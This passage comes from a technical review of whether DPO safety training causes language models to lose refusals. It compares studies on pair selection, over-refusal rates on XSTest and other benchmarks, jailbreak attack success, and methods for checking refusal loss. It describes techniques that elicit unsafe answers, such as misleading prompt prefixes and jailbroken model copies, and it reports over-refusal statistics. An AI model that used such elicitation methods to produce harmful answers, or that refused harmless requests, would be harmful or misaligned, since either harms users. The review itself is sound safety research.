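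The method was also tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Attack success on the AutoDAN benchmark fell from 81.7 per cent to 0.2 per cent with the pairs the method selected and to 6.5 per cent with random pairs, so most of the improvement at that size came from training on safety pairs, however they were chosen.

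None of this tests whether the method prevents the loss of refusals. The two responses in these datasets usually differ sharply, as *DOG-DPO* acknowledges, and DPO on the full set already made the models safer. The published training curves show only the loss and the margin, which cannot reveal displacement. Near-identical pairs have low strength, which suggests that the method would avoid many pairs of two refusals, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented the drop in refusals.

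### What the remedies cost

Filtering by CHES score takes little compute but needs a lot of data. To get 370 training pairs, a developer has to sample responses to about 7,400 prompts at a 5 per cent cut-off, or about 2,500 at 15 per cent. The number of prompts needed also grows as the model gets safer. The right cut-off for another dataset is unknown, and finding it means training several times and measuring refusals after each run.

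An SFT term keeps all the data but adds a setting to tune. Razin and colleagues needed nine runs per model to choose it, and the best value differed tenfold between the two models. With IPO, values below 10 had no noticeable effect, and the best for both models was 1,000, the largest they tried. People have to label both refusals and harmful answers to make gold pairs. These pairs also bring in text the model did not write, which led to over-refusal for the Index SLM developers.

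Razin and colleagues report refusal rates only on unsafe prompts, so their results don't show whether the three remedies also made models refuse harmless prompts more often. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. This gap is most important for the filter, which raised refusal rates the most and whose training data included no harmless prompts to counteract over-refusal.

Zhao and colleagues tested for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. Llama's refusal rate started at 40.9 per cent and was 40.7 after DOOR, 44.0 after W-DOOR and 45.6 after DPO. The starting rate is surprisingly high, so the differences between methods are more informative than the levels. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Gemma lost about 3 points with either version of DOOR and nearly 6 with DPO. DOOR requires a jailbroken copy of the model to write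 the harmful answers, along with manual checks, and W-DOOR also needs a separate DPO run.

On Llama-3.2-3B, selecting pairs with *DOG-DPO* and training on them took under two hours, compared with almost 13 for DPO on all the pairs. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 12.8 to 15.7 per cent, slightly less than it did after training on all the pairs, and scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The 8-billion-parameter model lost about one point on that test, as it did with random selection.

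All of these safety experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and *DOG-DPO* fully trained only the two smaller models. The SFT term is the only remedy with a result on a much larger model. Pang and colleagues used it to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on maths, but they did not test refusals.

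## What other safety training runs with DPO found

Other developers have used DPO to teach models to refuse, and their safety runs described here mostly increased refusals or left them unchanged. Razin and colleagues trained a model that already refused most unsafe requests, using two of its own samples per prompt. The runs described here used different starting models, preference pairs and safety measures, so they help to show when models keep refusing after DPO but can't confirm or refute the drop in refusals on SORRY-Bench.

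### Pairs that set a refusal against a harmful answer

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, had too few contrasting pairs for DPO. They had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on reasoning about safety policies, generated with AIDSAFE, their method in which language-model agents take turns extending and correcting a draft. They then sampled several answers from this model to each of 3,000 new prompts and used ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, to pick the best and worst. The best and worst answers followed the policies about equally well, so the researchers concluded that the model would learn little from them in DPO. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs can also do harm.

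Their solution was to make the rejected answers worse. They sampled both answers from the same model, but put misleading statements in front of the prompt only for the answer to reject. A second language model, which they call an ear-whisperer, wrote these statements. The researchers refined them over 100 rounds, using ShieldGemma's scores to find the ones that drew out the least safe answers.

The Index SLM developers did the reverse, using a system prompt to obtain a refusal and leaving the rejected answer unchanged. Both methods can produce mixed pairs while keeping most of the text in the model's own style. However, Kumarage and colleagues warn that their method works less well on models with strong safety training, because misleading statements may no longer elicit harmful answers. The method could therefore be unsuitable for models like Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

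Before DPO, the Mistral model gave safe answers to 85.95 per cent of 200 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. DPO reportedly raised this to 94.22 per cent. The model's score for answering harmless questions in XSTest reportedly fell from 91.84 to 80.67 per cent, so needless refusals rose from about 8 to 19 per cent. If so, the model became more likely to refuse in general, the opposite of what happened to Gemma and Llama. ShieldGemma helped shape the training data and also judged the WildChat answers, which may have inflated the safety result.

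In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) also paired refusals with harmful answers, but the gains were smaller. Halloran trained eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters to refuse attacks on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets language models use outside tools and data. The attacks, which Halloran derived from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, are friendly requests without obviously harmful wording, such as a request to look through log files that may contain login details.

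For each attack, the preferred response was a fixed refusal message and the dispreferred response was the tool commands that would carry out the attack. The data also included harmless requests, with the correct tool commands as the preferred response and opposite commands, such as writing a file instead of reading it, as the dispreferred one. The dataset had 4,410 pairs in total. After training, the models still accepted nearly all of the harmless test requests.

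Halloran sampled ten answers to each of 115 test attacks and counted an attack as refused only if all ten answers refused. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, improved from refusing 23.8 per cent of the attacks to refusing 34 per cent, or about 12 more attacks.

This measure is much stricter than an ordinary refusal rate. A model with a 0.9 probability of refusing an attack in each answer would refuse ten times in a row only $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, of the time. Halloran's stated reason for using it is that one successful attack can give an intruder access to the whole system.

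The paper's averages across models conflict. It reports that the mean strict refusal rate fell from 8.5 per cent before DPO to 6.7 per cent afterwards, but it also reports an average improvement of 87 per cent. The 6.7 per cent figure is also too low. Llama-3.2-1B reached 23.9 per cent with the same loss, so it and the best model would bring the average of the eight models to 7.2 per cent even if the other six scored zero. The figures for individual models are better evidence, and they show modest gains for most models.

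### Whose words the pairs contain

In both of these studies, the model or the researcher supplied a safe answer as the preferred response. Developers can also take preferred responses from human writers or stronger models. The Index SLM developers decided against using human-written refusals for their 1.9-billion-parameter model because these caused over-refusal and forgetting. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a final training set of more than 100,000 pairs, which covered writing and instruction following as well as safety.

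Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of preference pairs on a larger scale. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same SFT, half of it on safety data. They then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with seven ways of making the pairs. In four, they used a reward model or human labels to choose between candidate answers. In the other three, the rejected answer always came from the model being trained and the preferred answer from another source.

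They tested each model on 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The table gives the averages over the six models.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Judged harmful | No refusal phrase |
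|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 14% | 54% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 36% |
| Preferred by SafeRLHF's labellers | Rejected by the labellers | 26% | 74% |
| Best from 6 models of similar size | Worst from the same 6 | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own answer | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's answer | The model's own answer | 55% | 85% |
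| Preferred by SafeRLHF's labellers | The model's own answer | 57% | 86% |

Wang and colleagues compared seven data sources and found that pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave the lowest rate of judged harm in all six models. This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, whose models lost refusals after training on such pairs. But Wang and colleagues report no scores from before DPO, so their results don't show whether any data source raised or lowered refusals.

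They also selected pairs differently, sampling several answers per prompt and keeping the best and the worst. This produces more mixed pairs than sampling two answers. If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.8, two independent samples include both a refusal and a compliant answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for eight samples. The reward model also ranked the answers for safety, whereas PairRM, which Razin and colleagues used to break ties, ranks them for general quality.

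Which data is best depends on the measure of harm. By refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models did better than the model's own answers for five of the six models and tied for the sixth. The Mistral-7B-v0.1 run trained on answers from the six similar-sized models gave no refusal phrase 89 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o judged only 3 per cent of its answers fully harmful. A model with these scores might evade a request, answer it badly or refuse in unusual words. A low harm score or a missing refusal phrase is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model has kept its refusals.

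Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last three rows to how easily the model could tell the two responses apart. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model itself wrote the rejected one, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the two groups of responses almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the model learned surface features of the text instead of what makes a response safe. This fits how DPO weights its updates, because a pair has little influence once its margin is large.

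They could not identify the features, though. Starting from a run with an attack success rate of 51 per cent, they matched the average length of the two groups, removed formatting marks, and kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant. The rates after these changes were 49, 60 and 53 per cent. Each rate has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 test prompts, so none of the three changes clearly helped.

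Across all the runs, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well. Pairs that were hard to separate also did worse, perhaps because their labels carried too little information about safety. The CHES filter, however, keeps the pairs whose responses differ most. Razin and colleagues applied it to pairs in which one model wrote both responses, so a large difference probably meant that one response was a refusal and the other complied. When the responses come from two sources, a large difference may only mean that different models wrote them. A CHES score can't distinguish these cases, so the filter may not work as well on data from mixed sources.

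The same reasoning may explain why gold pairs worked for Razin and colleagues even though other models wrote them. Both responses in each pair came from the same varied set of models, so the model being trained could not reduce the loss just by favouring outside text over its own.

### Near-perfect training metrics and unchanged answers

Manacá, a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, had no refusals to lose. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes three attempts at DPO, two on the first version of the chat model and one on the second. The first attempt used pairs extracted from the harmful part of a public dataset. The second paired a refusal with the harmful answer the model had given. The third used about 28,400 harmless and harmful pairs from one outside dataset, and a second public dataset.

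The second attempt is the most informative because the developers published its training metrics. One run of 24 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ barely changed the margin. The other run, of 153 steps at twice that rate, produced the near-perfect metrics mentioned earlier, but the model refused none of the held-out requests.

The metrics also show that this was not displacement. If "reward" has its usual meaning in DPO, it is $\beta$ times the increase in a response's log-probability over the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the preferred responses' average reward of +0.85 means their log-probability rose by about 8.5, making them roughly 5,000 times more likely. The scaled margin was 1.03, so the log-probability of the harmful answers fell by about 1.8. Training moved both responses in the intended direction, but refusals remained too unlikely for the model to produce one.

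The model could learn to refuse. The developers later trained the second version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 3,500 examples, of which 1,539 were refusals and most of the rest were general instructions. Before this, it refused 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 97.2 per cent of 218 held-out harmful requests and 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless ones. Unlike DPO, SFT keeps raising the probability of a refusal until the refusal is likely.

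Halloran found a similar ceiling in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. Its DPO training converged within 15 epochs, and training for 30 or 90 epochs only doubled its strict refusal rate. Adding relevant examples from the same training data to each prompt, without any training, raised that rate more than tenfold, to 19.3 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 73.4 per cent with such examples and 34 per cent with DPO. These models could recognise many of the attacks when given examples in the prompt, but the preference training did not make them do so reliably.

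### Refusals lost without safety pairs

Refusals can also disappear during training that has nothing to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the last text used in a model's pretraining changes how it responds to later training. They continued pretraining a partly trained 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open research model, on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or text about safety. After the same SFT, which included refusals, the two versions refused 89.5 and 88.2 per cent of harmful requests.

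The researchers next trained both versions on general preferences. UltraFeedback supplied 60,000 pairs scored by AI judges, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, supplied about 20,000. They also trained the models with reinforcement learning on two kinds of arithmetic problem, rewarding correct answers. The table shows how far the refusal rate fell, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three runs.

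| Training after SFT | Web-text version | Safety-text version |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena | 9.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisor | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, reaching a target number | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

A plausible explanation for the DPO losses is that people and AI judges tend to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. The model would then learn to comply from the preferences themselves, even without likelihood displacement. But Lu and colleagues don't report how many pairs contain refusals or which response was preferred in them, and their checks on the models' internal changes did not identify a mechanism.

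Arithmetic training involves no preference pairs or harmful prompts, but it still lowered the models' refusal rates by 6 to 18 points. Some of the loss under DPO may therefore come from further training of any kind. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the two versions ranked held-out preference pairs correctly about half the time, no better than chance. A developer who checked only preference accuracy would have missed the 24 to 32 point fall in refusals.

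Both versions also lost fewer refusals when Lu and colleagues lowered the DPO learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$. This adds to the concern about the high learning rate in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment.

These models are poor stand-ins for a finished chatbot because they were pretrained on only about 49 billion tokens, roughly 1 per cent of OLMo-2's full pretraining. They scored about 25 per cent on a four-option knowledge test, no better than guessing. After the same DPO on UltraFeedback, the web-text version with full pretraining still refused 99.7, 70.9 and 84.7 per cent of the three sets of harmful requests, while the early version refused about 57 per cent on average. More pretraining seems to make refusals more robust, although the comparison covers only one small model size from one family.

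Safety training can also make a model less safe without a preference loss. Kumarage and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already gave safe answers to 95.5 per cent of the WildChat prompts, on existing safe responses mixed with general instructions. Its score fell 36 points to 59.4 per cent, about as large a drop as those in Razin and colleagues' experiment, although supervised fine-tuning has no dispreferred response to push down. The training seems to have damaged the model more broadly, because its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 75.8 to 55.7 per cent. When the researchers added reasoning about safety policies to the training responses, the model's WildChat score instead rose slightly, from 95.5 to 96.5 per cent.

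### Telling the causes apart

A low refusal rate after DPO can have at least three causes. Displacement may have moved probability from refusals to harmful answers that the data never favoured, the preference data may have favoured compliance and taught the model to comply, or the training may have been too weak to change the model's behaviour. The loss curve looks much the same in all three cases, and each calls for a different measurement.

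| Cause | Measurement | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Log-probability of the preferred refusals, and the refusal rate, after training on pairs with no preferred harmful answer | Both fall |
| Preferences that favour compliance | A judge's labels for both responses in every pair on an unsafe prompt | Harmful answers are often preferred, and a rerun without those pairs keeps the refusals |
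| Training too weak | Refusal rate of newly sampled answers before and after training | It barely changes, even if the margin grows |

A drop in both the log-probability of preferred refusals and the refusal rate is evidence of harmful displacement only if the training pairs contain no preferred harmful answers. Both measurements are needed because the log-probability also fell in Razin and colleagues' filtered runs, where refusals increased. The condition on the pairs is needed because the refusal rate also falls when the data rewards compliance. Razin and colleagues' training on only two-refusal pairs meets this condition, to the extent that the judge labelled the responses correctly.

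If the data does reward harmful answers, those answers should usually gain probability, whereas displacement lowers the probability of the preferred responses. Lu and colleagues measured changes in log-probability on held-out UltraFeedback pairs but reported only their size, not their direction. Those pairs also come from general prompts, so the results may not apply to unsafe ones. Labelling the pairs and separately measuring the log-probabilities of preferred answers to unsafe prompts would show whether the preferences caused the 32-point loss.

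A large margin with an unchanged refusal rate suggests weak training, as in Manacá's second attempt. A model that already refused often before training may also change little, because it has little room to improve. For a model that seldom refuses, the probability that the first token begins a refusal is a more sensitive measure than the refusal rate, since it can rise for some time before any sampled answer changes.

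None of these measurements rules out that any further training weakens refusals, which would lower both the refusal rate and the log-probability of the preferred refusals, just as displacement does. A control run can distinguish the two explanations if it starts from the same model and makes updates of the same size on data without refusals or preferences, as Lu and colleagues did with arithmetic. Only the loss of refusals beyond the control's could then be due to the preference pairs.

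## How to check a safety-tuned model for lost refusals

At the end of a DPO safety run, a developer usually has the loss, the margin and the preference accuracy. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one, so it depends only on whether each margin is above zero. The loss also depends only on the margin. All three metrics compare two fixed responses, but a model that has lost a refusal writes a third response outside the pair. A model can therefore have nearly perfect training metrics and still refuse none of the harmful test requests, as Manacá did after its second DPO attempt.

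### Before training: count the pair types

The check that requires the least compute is to label the preference data, which needs no training. A judge model labels both responses in every pair that has an unsafe prompt, and the developer counts four types of pair: two refusals, two compliant answers, a refusal preferred to compliance, and compliance preferred to a refusal. Large numbers of the first two types recreate the conditions under which Razin and colleagues' models lost refusals. Pairs of the fourth type train the model to comply even without likelihood displacement.

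Pairs of the fourth type can get into a production dataset unnoticed. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied the DPO stage of OLMo-2, which used 378,341 pairs. The model's developers had sampled answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. Some of the pairs preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with about 7 per cent of harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. It rarely complied with the same requests without the extra instruction, and before DPO it almost never complied with either kind.

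To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri used the model's internal activations to compare the change in its answers with the difference between the two responses in each training pair. They then retrained the model without the 30,000 best-matching pairs, and harmful answers fell to 2.9 per cent. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead lowered the rate to 1.7 per cent. Ranking the pairs with a judge model worked less well, so a count based on a judge's labels will miss some of the pairs that matter. Judging the whole dataset is cheap, though, at about $500 by their estimate.

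A judge's mistakes also distort the count. If every pair contains two refusals and the judge mistakes one refusal in ten for compliance, it will wrongly label 18 per cent of the pairs as mixed ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). A developer should therefore read a sample of the pairs labelled as mixed before relying on them.

### During training: track the preferred refusals

DPO code already computes the log-probability of each preferred response, so logging it takes almost no extra work. The developer should average it separately over the pairs whose preferred response is a refusal, because a rise in the probability of preferred harmful answers could otherwise hide a fall in that of preferred refusals. Long responses can also dominate the average, so it is useful to count the pairs whose preferred response lost probability.

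A fall in the probability of the preferred responses does not show which responses are gaining probability, and refusals rose in Razin and colleagues' filtered runs despite such a fall. A fall is therefore a reason to sample answers from the model before training continues. A rise is more reassuring, but the model may still have become more compliant on prompts outside the dataset.

### Before and after: sample answers and read them

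The decisive check is to compare the model's own answers before and after DPO, using the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. The developer measures refusals and harmful compliance separately on unsafe prompts, because some answers are neither, and measures over-refusal on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

A high refusal rate on unsafe prompts can hide a model's tendency to refuse safe ones. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that on XSTest, a model trained with standard DPO refused 99 per cent of the unsafe prompts but answered only 41 per cent of the safe ones. With a weighted version of the loss, refusals of unsafe prompts fell by 2 percentage points and answers to safe prompts rose by 12.

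Refusals can also be too poorly written to be useful. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, after SFT followed by DPO, models given safety training in Hausa refused every harmful test prompt and only 11 per cent of the harmless ones. However, 94 to 95 per cent of the refusals were of low linguistic quality, whereas SFT alone had produced refusals of medium or high quality 32 to 45 per cent of the time. According to the paper, this is because DPO rewards a refusal for being preferred to compliance and does not reward fluent Hausa.

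The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. Lu and colleagues found that after DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, the refusal rate of the web-text version of their model fell by 1.6 points on AdvBench, 10.2 on BeaverTails and 15.5 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would have seen almost no change.

The test should also include the training prompts. If refusals fall on those, the first possible cause to check is the preference pairs themselves. If refusals fall only on held-out prompts, the drop comes from training on other data. The held-out set should include requests from other datasets and disguised harmful requests. With OLMo-2, adding a word limit can be enough to disguise a request.

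### How many prompts the test needs

If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ unsafe prompts, with one response to each, the 95 per cent interval around the measured rate is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a refusal rate of 74.4 per cent in Razin and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, the confidence interval is about ±11 points with the experiment's 65 test prompts and about ±4.4 with its 370 training prompts. A change in the rate is more uncertain, because the rates before and after training are both uncertain. The table treats the two measurements as independent. Its last column gives the chance that a real drop of 5 points would be statistically significant.

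| Prompts | Starting rate | Drop of 41 points | Drop of 5 points | Chance of detecting 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | ±10.6 | 41 ± 16 | 5 ± 15 | 9% |
| 370 | ±4.4 | 41 ± 6.5 | 5 ± 6.5 | 33% |
| 1,260 | ±2.4 | 41 ± 3.5 | 5 ± 3.5 | 80% |

Either of the first two sets is enough to reveal a collapse like Llama's, but neither can reliably reveal a 5-point drop.

Using the same prompts before and after training gives a more precise estimate of the change in refusal rate, because the developer can count the prompts on which the model changed its answer. If 10 per cent of 370 prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 5 per cent switch the other way, the interval around the 5-point drop shrinks from ±6.5 to ±3.9 points. The gain is smaller when more prompts switch in both directions.

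Judge errors increase the number of prompts needed. If the judge mislabels 10% of refusals and 10% of compliant answers, a 5-point drop in the refusal rate looks like a 4-point drop, and detecting it takes about 2,150 prompts instead of 1,260.

Sampling more answers per prompt is a weak substitute for adding prompts. Most of the variation in Llama's refusals probably came from differences between prompts, so 100 answers to each of 65 prompts would narrow the interval only from about ±10.6 to ±9.3. Repeated sampling is more useful for finding rare harmful answers. If a model complies with a prompt 7 per cent of the time, a single sample will usually miss it, but 100 samples almost never will. Xiao and Aranguri drew 100 answers to each of 120 prompts for this or a similar reason, and calculated their intervals by resampling the prompts.

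These intervals describe one trained model. A run with a different random seed might lose more or fewer refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) handles this by training Gemma-4-12B-it five times on the same pairs and reporting each run's refusal rate. The prompts are 1,319 harmless and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The paper warns that its toxic-prompt score measures refusal behaviour, not whether the answers are safe.

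### When fewer refusals are the goal

Some developers now want their models to refuse less, even on sensitive prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 and which is based on the safety of the model's answer. Refusal training instead makes the model judge the user's intent, which is easy to hide. For example, when asked for the details of a circuit that ignites a firework compound, OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused if the wording sounded suspicious and gave full specifications if it sounded technical.

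It has two stages. In the SFT stage, a reasoning model reads the safety policy and writes an example answer in one of three ways: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. A judge model removes the unsafe examples. The reinforcement learning stage then scores each answer for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two:

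$$r = h \cdot s$$

For instance, dangerous instructions with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ score 0. A bare refusal with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.2$ scores 0.2, and a safe general explanation with $h = 0.6$ scores 0.6. The model therefore scores higher when it replaces bare refusals with safe help.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, where the intent is unclear, and was about as safe as the refusal-trained model on malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against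 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time, and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30 per cent of the time.

Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the failures were probably milder. OpenAI also rewrote its policy to allow high-level information that it had previously refused. An automated grader using the new policy therefore accepts answers that would have failed under the old policy, so the human ratings are better evidence. The method uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each answer, so its success is little evidence of whether DPO could achieve the same.

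If a developer wants the model to give safe partial answers, a classifier that looks only for refusals would count each of those answers as a lost refusal. The check has to measure whether the model gives harmful answers and how severe they are.

| Refusals of unsafe requests | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | Any change | Lost refusals |
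| Fall | No rise | Fall or no change | Safe partial answers replacing refusals |
| Rise | Fall | Rise | More refusing in general |
| No change | No change | Fall | Better recognition of harmless requests |

### What open developers have documented

The fullest public record of a DPO stage comes from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built the preference pairs for their Instruct models by collecting four answers to each prompt, two of them from deliberately weaker models, and having GPT-4.1 choose the best and the worst. The prompts included safety, code, maths and chat. The paper reports safety scores after each stage of training, and the table shows some of them for the 32-billion-parameter model, as means of three runs.

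| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful prompts refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmless prompts answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Average of six safety benchmarks | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO made the model safer on HarmBench, a set of mostly direct harmful requests, but the model refused 32 points less often on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The average score fell by only about 3 points, partly because it combines this result with WildJailbreak's score on harmless prompts written in the same style, which the model had become much more willing to answer. A developer therefore has to look at each test separately. These scores can't show whether the cause was displacement or a preference for helpful answers in the training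 pairs.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes multilingual safety training for the Swiss model Apertus-8B, which used a different kind of data. All its DPO pairs are on-policy. For harmless prompts, the preferred response is a helpful answer and the dispreferred one is a needless refusal, which the developers forced from the model if it didn't refuse by itself. These mixed pairs train the model directly against over-refusal. The developers tested safety, over-refusal and general ability after each stage, and had other judge models relabel 5,000 answers.

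*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs worked better for Llama-3.1-8B than DPO on the larger dataset. In both cases, the developers changed the pairs and kept the ordinary loss. The *Index SLM Technical Report* also describes standard DPO, but its before-and-after test of the chat model uses more than 300 prompts in five categories, none of which is safety.

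Later training can change how often a model refuses, so the tests have to cover the model that the developer will release. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, a small Qwen model refused 69 per cent of harmless test prompts after DPO and 32 per cent after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Reinforcement learning restored 9 percentage points of refusals on disguised prompts in the larger Olmo model, but the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model lost another 3 points.

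### When to trust a DPO safety stage

A developer has good reason to trust the DPO stage if most of its safety pairs contrast a correctly labelled refusal with a harmful answer, and if the released model gives harmful answers no more often than the model did before DPO. That comparison needs several prompt sets, including disguised requests, and more than a thousand prompts if a drop of a few percentage points in the refusal rate would matter.

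Developers need more evidence when the starting model already refused most unsafe requests and they sampled only two answers per prompt, because most pairs will then contain two refusals. They also need more evidence for a second or third round of on-policy training, and for general preference data in which nobody has counted how often a harmful answer was preferred.

Outsiders can rarely compare a model's refusals before and after DPO, because developers rarely publish the checkpoint from just before DPO. Finding the cause of any lost refusals also requires the preference pairs. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo-2 because, by their account, it belonged to the only recent and competitive model family with both published. For most other models, outsiders can test only the final version, so they can measure how often it refuses but not whether DPO made it refuse less.
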